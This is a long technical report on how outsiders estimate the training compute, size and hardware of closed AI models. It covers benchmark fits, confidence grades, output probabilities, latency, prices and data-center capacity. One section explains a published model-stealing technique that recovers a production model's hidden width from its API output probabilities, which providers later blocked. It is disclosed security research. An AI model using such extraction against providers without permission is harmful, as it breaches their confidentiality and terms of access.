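The remaining method works backward from performance. Models that used more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a score carries some information about the compute behind it. The relationship usually follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near the score for random guessing, climbs, and flattens near the maximum. A common form is:

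score = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, L the guessing score, U the maximum, m the midpoint of the climb and k its steepness. Analysts fit the curve to models of known compute. They then solve the equation for x to find the compute that corresponds to another model's score:

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − L) / (U − score))

The precision of the compute estimate depends on where the score falls on the curve. On an imaginary multiple-choice test with a guessing score of 25, a maximum of 100 and a steepness of 1.2, a rise from 60 to 65 points corresponds to 1.7 times as much compute, and a rise from 90 to 95 to 4.4 times as much. Scores on a test that the best models have nearly mastered are therefore weak evidence of how much compute those models used.

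Noise is a problem even in the middle of the curve, because small errors in score become large errors in estimated compute. When Epoch AI used sigmoid fits to predict combined scores on two large benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, its predictions missed by 6 percentage points on average. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that scores 6 points higher for reasons unrelated to compute would therefore appear to have used about three times as much compute.

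Because training methods have improved, newer models outperform older ones that used the same compute. A curve relating benchmark scores to training compute therefore overestimates the compute of new models if it is fitted to old ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then took the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks. It excluded reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because the extra computation during use raises their scores.

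A more cautious use of the same idea would be to estimate only the minimum compute a model needed to reach its score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits sigmoids to scores near the top of the range that models attain at each level of pretraining compute. Finding a score on such a curve and reading off the corresponding compute gives roughly that minimum. The minimum falls whenever training methods improve, so estimating it also requires recent models whose compute is known.

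Epoch AI tested its procedure on models whose training compute was known. It left out one model or one whole family at a time and estimated the compute of the omitted models from the rest.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
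| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Across all the data, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates in the table are too high. The estimates wrongly place Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama model above the European threshold.

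The test also had to use models whose developers publish their inputs, but analysts need the method for models with unpublished inputs. If closed developers train models more efficiently than open ones, which seems plausible but is hard to check, the estimates for their models will tend to be too high.

### The confidence grades

Epoch AI defines its confidence grades as 90 percent intervals, so if the intervals are accurate, about nine in ten true values lie inside them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates this definition to June 2024. The table uses the examples of evidence that Our World in Data reproduces.

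| Grade | Interval, either way | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | A technical paper that gives the chips and the time |
| Likely | 10× | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, the size of a data center |
| Speculative | 31× | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ | The compute of other models with similar abilities |

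If a paper reports 30,000 H100s running for 45 days, the compute estimate would be graded Confident. The chips run for a total of 32.4 million hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, at a plausible utilization of 30 to 50 percent, they perform between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range is much narrower than the grade allows, so a Confident estimate is often more precise than its grade implies.

Epoch AI gives each record one grade for compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on the most uncertain of the three, so the grade can also understate how well outsiders know the others. Epoch AI marks Speculative values on its charts with a small question mark. Some of these values come from leaks, and others from statements too vague to narrow the range much, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

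Epoch AI does not label its compute estimates the same way everywhere. Its list of 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP sorts estimates into "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative". GPT-4 is Low-precision on this list but Speculative in the database documentation. xAI's Grok 3 is High-precision, although the estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is based on statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk, and on the available hardware and training time. A reader who sees only this label could easily assume that xAI had published a full account.

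### GPT-4, Grok 4 and GPT-5

GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated with the hardware method from secondhand reports. OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data in an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which the news site Transformer describes in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, these inputs give between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the published estimate corresponds to a utilization of 31 to 35 percent.

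If the leak is accurate, the estimate is probably right to within a factor of two. The wide Speculative grade reflects doubt about the leak itself, and its range runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's compute and less than a third of PaLM's, which is hard to believe for a model that OpenAI trained later and that performed much better. The grade applies to all estimates based on this kind of evidence, and the one for GPT-4 is probably among the more certain.

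GPT-4 also serves as a reference point for other models. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3 Opus used a similar amount of compute. It bases its compute estimate for Inflection-2.5 partly on a claim by the developer, the startup Inflection, that it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. An error in the GPT-4 figure could therefore affect the estimates for other companies' models.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a value, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts the chip time at 246 million H100-hours. The analysts started from what they knew about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much further xAI had scaled up the training. They warn that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant.

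The two Grok 4 figures are hard to reconcile. Dividing the FLOP total by the chip time gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, which is 56 percent of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers and above the usual range of 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, the same chip time would produce 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, which would double the peak speed and resolve the discrepancy, but this is a guess. Transformer mentions a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls it dubious and says other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

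Epoch AI calculated the widely quoted $490 million training cost of Grok 4 by multiplying the estimated chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour, so the cost cannot be used to check that estimate. A second cost calculation, based on the price of buying the chips, uses the same estimate, as do the figures for electricity, water and carbon emissions. An error in the estimated chip-hours would make all of these figures wrong.

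For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the analysts published a comparison with GPT-4.5 instead of a compute figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every earlier numbered GPT model had used more training compute than the one before.

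Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New forms of reinforcement learning then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

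In the article's approximate example, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. The analysts believe OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because it was under pressure to release something soon. Applying them to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, time and high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had.

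The weak point in the argument is the amount of reinforcement learning. Under the article's illustrative costs, GPT-5 would have used more training compute than GPT-4.5 if OpenAI had raised post-training spending from $2 million to more than $182 million, about 91 times as much. The article also cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, a 91-fold increase takes just under eight months, and GPT-5 was released eleven months after September 2024. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that OpenAI could not keep up that pace. The article gives sensible reasons for this, but they concern likely obstacles, and it has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning to support them.

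GPT-4.5's training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's test scores, about three times GPT-4's compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports a tenfold increase in pretraining over GPT-4, which would mean about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper limit that "less than GPT-4.5" sets for GPT-5 therefore differs by a factor of about three, depending on which figure is used. Transformer repeats the judgment about GPT-5 but cites Epoch as the source, so its article is not independent confirmation.

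### Checks against later disclosures

The best test of these methods would be to compare an outside estimate of a closed model's training compute with a total its developer published later. None of the 33 entries on Epoch AI's list allows this comparison. Inflection reported a total of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, but it did so when it announced the model, so there was no earlier estimate to check.

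Inflection's models allow an indirect check on the compute estimate for GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, the GPT-4 estimate implies that Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Inflection reported for the older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumes that the newer model used at least as much as the older one and raises its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same assumption would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, at least 19 percent above the published estimate.

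The figures agree well, but this is a weak check. The assumption may be false, because a company can improve a model without using more compute. Inflection was also a competitor with no obvious access to OpenAI's records, and its "40 percent" figure may have come from the same leaked information as the estimate it appears to support.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, provided another partial check when he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates from the model's test scores that training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, that much compute takes 25 million H100-hours and costs $50 million, which fits Amodei's remark. But any cost from $20 million to $90 million would fit about as well, and that range corresponds to 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remark can therefore rule out a tenfold error in the estimate,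 but not a twofold one.

Public information therefore indicates only the rough size of closed models, with no measured error rate. The nearest substitute is the average error of 2.2 in the test on held-out models, which applies only to estimates from benchmark scores. Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether nine in ten Speculative values lie within their intervals.

### What counts as training compute

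Newer training practices make training compute harder to define and to estimate. When pretraining took 100 times as much compute as everything after it, an analyst could count only pretraining and underestimate the total by about 1 percent. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, counting only pretraining misses half the total.

The rule of six does not work for reinforcement learning. The model first generates many attempts at a task, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. The developer then trains it on some or all of these attempts, at about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token used in training. To calculate the total, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer threw away, none of which is visible in the finished model.

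Chip time is also a poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If a developer spends as many chip-hours on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, but at a quarter of the utilization, total chip time doubles while the number of operations rises by only 25 percent. A company that says it has doubled its training effort could mean either chip time or operations.

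Some models train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. The answer can change the total by more than any measurement error. The table shows a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and pretrains on 20 trillion tokens. Of these, 2 trillion were written by a model ten times its size that was trained on 30 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model then writes 5 trillion tokens and trains on all of them.

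| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the writing of the synthetic text | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the training of the larger model | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

The largest of the four totals is about 17 times the smallest, and an outsider could defend any of them. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which case applies. Amodei said that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which settles the question for that model if one accepts his word.

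Reuse of earlier models causes a similar problem. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total for any model built from it. This makes sense for one model, but adding up the totals for ten products built on the same base would count the base's training run ten times. Epoch AI avoids this repetition in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by not counting new versions of the same base separately. According to Epoch AI, the database's training time column leaves out the time spent on a previously published base model. For such a model, multiplying the listed time by the speed of the chips gives less than the recorded compute.

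Recording the components of training compute in separate columns partly solves the problem of differing definitions. The copy of the database on DataHub, a site that republishes public datasets, has fields for post-training compute, synthetic data compute and base model compute, along with upper and lower bounds. With these values, readers could apply whichever definition suited their question. But the fields are hard to fill because developers who withhold the total rarely publish its parts.

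All these totals exclude experiments, because Epoch AI defines training compute as the final run alone. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A final run costing a few hundred million dollars is a small part of either sum. GPT-5's final run likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's analysts think OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

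### Closed models of 2026

On 22 September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its analysts therefore either had no estimate for the leading closed models of 2026 or put them below that figure.

On 24 November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP included no models from 2026, so it gave no confidence grades for them. It also lacked GPT-5 and Grok 4, and it still described Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as being in training. A model's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

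Missing compute values make forecasts hard to test. Epoch AI extrapolated from past growth and projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its published estimates above that level include Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, though it marks the Claude Opus 4 estimate "Speculative". Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The database lacks values for the closed models of 2026, so readers cannot tell whether companies trained fewer very large models than projected or did not report their training compute.

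## Inferring a closed model's size from its outputs, speed and price

Outsiders can infer something about a closed model's size from its answers, speed and price. In 2024, researchers recovered the exact width of several OpenAI models from their output probabilities, and providers then restricted access to those probabilities. Speed and price set only loose limits on size, and estimates based on tests of obscure knowledge can be off by a factor of three or more.

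### Output probabilities

Before it chooses a token, a language model condenses everything it has computed into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. The length of the list is the model's width, typically a few thousand. The final layer turns this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 100,000 entries in GPT-4, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities:

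scores = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, with d entries, and W is a table of parameters with d columns and one row per token. The 100,000 scores cannot vary independently, because they all depend on the same d numbers. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 3, each set of three scores is a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points lie on one plane. Someone who saw enough of these points would notice the plane and conclude that the width was 2.

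The same reasoning works for large models. Once an observer has collected d independent outputs, every further output is a combination of those already seen. Rounding errors make this only approximately true, so researchers measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction and look for the point where the variation drops almost to zero.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first estimated the widths of six open models from their outputs. Five of the estimates were within one dimension of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then measured the widths of five of its closed models.

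| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. No estimate of training compute has ever been checked this directly.

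Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time and published a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. Across nearly 6,000 outputs, the variation dropped between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. The guess is reasonable, but OpenAI has not always used powers of two, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

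Providers' APIs returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Both teams used these two features together to reconstruct the full set of scores. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought removing the score adjustment altogether would be effective, though customers use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

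A provider could also falsify the measurement. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dummy dimensions that barely affected its predictions. Even without deception, the measurement overstates the number of dimensions that carry content when a model contains a certain kind of narrow layer, according to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026).

Even a correct width does not determine the parameter count, which also depends on the number of layers and the architecture. The layers of a standard Transformer contain roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this gives 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. A width of 4,096 gives 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers and 12.9 billion with 64. If the 32-layer model were a mixture of experts, with eight feed-forward blocks in each layer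 and two used for each token, it would have about 36 billion parameters in total and 11 billion active.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width have about that many, and unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

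### Speed and price

To write a token, the chips that run a model have to read all of its active parameters from memory. The speed of that memory, called its bandwidth, therefore limits how large the active part can be:

active parameters ≤ bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 75 tokens per second in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Suppose OpenAI runs Sol on groups of eight chips, each of which can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, and stores each parameter in one byte. A group can then read 38.4 trillion bytes per second, or 512 billion bytes in the time it takes to generate one token. Under these assumptions, Sol has at most 512 billion active parameters. The table shows how this limit changes under other assumptions.

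| Assumed setup | Upper limit on active parameters |
|---|---|
| 8 chips, 2 bytes per parameter | 256 billion |
| 8 chips, 1 byte per parameter | 512 billion |
| 8 chips, half a byte per parameter | 1.0 trillion |
| 16 chips, 1 byte per parameter | 1.0 trillion |
| 8 chips, 1 byte, 3 tokens per reading | 1.5 trillion |

Quantization stores parameters in fewer bytes, and customers cannot see how many bytes per parameter a provider uses. The last row shows the effect of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it reads its parameters only 25 times to produce 75 tokens.

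A model's speed sets no lower limit on its size. Providers batch many customers' requests together so that they can read the parameters once for all of them. Larger batches make each token cheaper but can slow down each customer's responses, so a slow model may be a small one that many customers are sharing.

Batching, or serving many customers at once, makes price even harder to interpret. Epoch AI has valued an hour on an Nvidia H200 chip at $3, or $24 for a group of eight. If the group serves one customer at 75 tokens per second, it generates 270,000 tokens in an hour, at a cost of about $89 per million. If it serves 100 customers at once, each at that speed, the cost falls to about 89 cents per million. Outsiders know neither the size of the batch nor the provider's profit margin.

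Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to size. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. The company credits improvements to both its models and the way it runs them, so the lower price doesn't show that Terra is half the size of GPT-5.5.

Comparing two models from the same company is more informative, since its margins and hardware are likely to be similar for both. Epoch AI used such a comparison to argue that GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $10, according to the news site The Decoder, and generated 100 to 150 tokens per second. Using an internal cost model, Epoch AI estimated that a provider could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second only with a model much smaller than GPT-4.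 The sixfold price difference supports the conclusion that GPT-4o is smaller, but an estimate of its size relative to GPT-4 can't be converted into a parameter count while GPT-4's size remains unpublished.

### Delays on long prompts

A model's response time can also reveal something about its design. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models took to produce their first token for prompts ranging from about 50,000 to as many as 900,000 tokens. The analysts turned off reasoning, asked for a one-word answer and put a new number in each prompt so that the provider could not reuse earlier work. They shuffled the prompt lengths to separate the effect of length from changes in server traffic.

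Transformers traditionally use full attention, in which the model compares each token in the prompt with all the tokens before it. Doubling the prompt then quadruples the number of comparisons. Other operations, including those that use most of the parameters, grow only in proportion to the prompt. The analysts therefore fitted a curve with both kinds of growth:

delay = α + βx + γx²

The delay is in seconds and x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A large γ suggests that full attention accounts for much of the computation.

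For Terra, γ was 8.0, with a 95 percent interval of about 6.8 to 9.1. Adding 10,000 tokens increased the delay by 0.07 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds for a prompt of one million. Sol's delays curved upward too. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the interval ran from −1.2 to 1.3, so the delay grew almost linearly. Measurements of Claude Opus 5 were much noisier, and its interval of −6.3 to 9.7 includes Terra's value, so the evidence about Opus is inconclusive.

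Epoch AI concludes that full attention probably plays a much smaller part in processing long prompts for the Claude models than for GPT-5.6. A developer could achieve this by replacing most full-attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, for example, have three linear layers for every full-attention layer. The results don't show which technique Anthropic uses, and differences in how the companies run their servers may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's designs may also be changing, since γ was 59 percent lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol.

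The linear part of the curve, which is weak evidence about size, was 5.5 seconds per million tokens for Terra and 11.6 for Sol. That would fit Sol having about twice as many active parameters and running on the same hardware. Output speeds suggest a smaller difference. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, Terra writes 104 tokens per second, 1.4 times as many as Sol. Terra is probably the smaller model, but OpenAI could produce either ratio by giving the two models different numbers of chips.

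### Knowledge of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the number of rare facts it can recall. Better training can teach a small model to reason well, but a model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store the year. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and earlier research put a model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model needs between two and five parameters for each such date.

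Li, of the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed 89 that had ambiguous or wrong answers. Many ask for founding years, and others ask for a computer scientist's specialty and an example of their work. He gave the questions to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = α × log₁₀(parameters) + β

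Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90 percent interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

The calibration also seems to stay valid over time. Among open models of the same size, scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points per month, while accuracy on Li's questions barely changed. Estimates of compute from ordinary benchmark scores lack this stability.

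For closed models, Li gives these estimates:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated total parameters | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

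The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably far too low, because Li counts refusals as wrong answers and newer Claude models refuse more often. Accuracy fell from 72.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1 percent for its successor, Sonnet 4, while the refusal rate on questions at the fifth level of obscurity rose from 15 to 85 percent. If the fall in accuracy reflected size alone, Sonnet 4 would be about 22 times smaller than its predecessor. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower limits.

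The largest estimates in the table rely on extrapolation. The line is anchored by only two sizes of a trillion parameters or more, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so the true uncertainty for GPT-5.5 is wider than its interval. The estimates also depend on how heavily the scoring penalizes wrong answers. Changing the penalty moves them by a factor of two to three for some companies but hardly affects the fit to open models, so that fit can't be used to determine which scoring rule is right for closed ones. Li dropped the penalty after outside reviewers found that his code did not match the scoring method described in an earlier version of the paper. He also says that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

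These estimates only partly agree with those from the other methods. GPT-4o scored 3.2 points below GPT-4, which would make GPT-4 about 1.6 times as large. GPT-4o also came out smaller in the estimate from price and speed, but the difference in scores is well within Li's margin of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2 percent, equivalent to about 250 billion parameters, or about 35 times the 7 billion active parameters that Finlayson and colleagues thought likely. At least one of these two estimates is badly wrong unless the teams tested different versions, or the model was a mixture of experts with a very large total parameter count, which Li's questions track better than the active count.

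### Repeating the measurements

Researchers can still test the width method on open-weight models, but they can no longer reproduce the 2024 closed-model results in the same way, because OpenAI has deprecated ada, babbage and babbage-002 and changed its interface. Epoch AI has released the code for its latency study, so anyone willing to pay for the requests can repeat it while the models remain on sale, though a different result might only mean that a provider had changed its servers. Epoch AI's cost model for the GPT-4o estimate is internal, so others can check its public inputs but not its calculations.

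Li's study could in principle be repeated, but the paper is inconsistent about access to the questions. Li announces the release of the full set and elsewhere argues that it should remain private, because developers might train on it. A second team could write new questions by the same procedure, which would be a stronger test than reusing the old ones.

Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens, and none of these methods measures that. By the rule of six, a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10²⁵ on 40 trillion. The European threshold lies between those totals, so a customer could not tell from the model's width, speed or price whether its training compute exceeded the threshold.

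## What chips, electricity and company accounts reveal

Developers that no longer publish figures for their training runs still rent chips, use electricity and report to shareholders. Analysts can use this evidence to estimate the computing capacity of a site or a whole company, usually more precisely than the compute used for a single closed model. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, give or take nearly 30 percent. But companies also use that capacity to serve customers and run experiments, and their accounts rarely show how much they used for a particular model.

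### Chip sales

Sales figures cover more of the world's AI hardware than any other source. Epoch AI converts the published revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, into numbers of chips. It relies on Amazon's statements for Trainium chips and on outside estimates for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Stanford HAI's figure for the same date was 17.1 million.

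A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Chip makers record revenue on delivery, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may then spend months in transit, in storage or in an unfinished building. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the usual delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six. The longer delay lowers the estimate by a quarter because the stock of chips is growing so fast.

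Using one average delay for every chip can cause a further error. Suppose the total number of chips sold to date grows from 100 to 300 over a year. If every chip takes a year to install, 100 are running at the end of that year. If a third of the chips start work at once and the rest take a year, 167 are running. There is little evidence about how delays vary, and they can change suddenly. In early 2025, for example, overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 chips for months.

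Sales figures also reveal little about who uses the chips, because most go to cloud companies that rent them out. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It did not name the company or state the amount. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers it very likely that Nvidia meant OpenAI.

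### Data centers

Satellite images and building permits cover fewer chips but help show where they are. A large data center's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations are visible from above, and its permit applications can include details of its power supply. Analysts combine this evidence with company statements to estimate how many chips a site holds and when they started running.

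The Colossus data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, are among the best documented. They belong to SpaceX, which acquired Grok's developer, xAI, and now calls it SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. Its satellite-based model suggests that the second group was not yet running in January. SpaceX has published its capacity for 31 March 2026 but not for the end of 2025, so Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of the second group was running at the turn of the year. Epoch AI is fairly sure of 554,000 H100 equivalents at that point, and up to 278,000 more depend on when the second group started running.

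More of a developer's capacity can be tracked this way when it is concentrated at fewer sites. The 554,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus make up 87 percent of the estimate for SpaceXAI. Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in Indiana that is part of Project Rainier, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 39 percent of Anthropic's estimated total. OpenAI's capacity was more scattered, and the only operating campus of its Stargate initiative was less powerful than the Indiana campus.

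Individual sites also grow at different rates. Colossus grew from about 554,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to around 1.4 million by mid-2026, a factor of 2.5. The Indiana campus added about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, an increase of about 43 percent. SpaceX had meanwhile rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. A satellite image would have shown the same buildings before and after that deal, so an analyst needs to know about the contract to assign the chips to the right developer.

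### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published several years of figures for its own capacity in units of electrical power. Its year-end figures are 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips by running the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The table gives the median and the 90 percent interval at each step.

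| Step | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Adjustment for what "power" includes | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Adjustment for errors in OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power of the computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Capacity in H100 equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

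The last step depends on which chips OpenAI rented. An H100 uses 1,275 watts as part of a server, and other data center equipment raises this by about 14 percent, to 1,453 watts. One megawatt (MW) therefore runs 688 H100s. The newer GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so one megawatt of GB200s provides the computing capacity of about 1,210 H100s. At 1,950 MW, a fleet of only H100s would have a capacity of 1.34 million H100 equivalents, and a fleet of only GB200s would have 2.36 million.

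OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so the analysts assume that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales to the whole market about a quarter earlier, though the length of that delay is uncertain. This assumption seems reasonable for a company that rented mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. It gives an average of about 890 H100 equivalents per megawatt.

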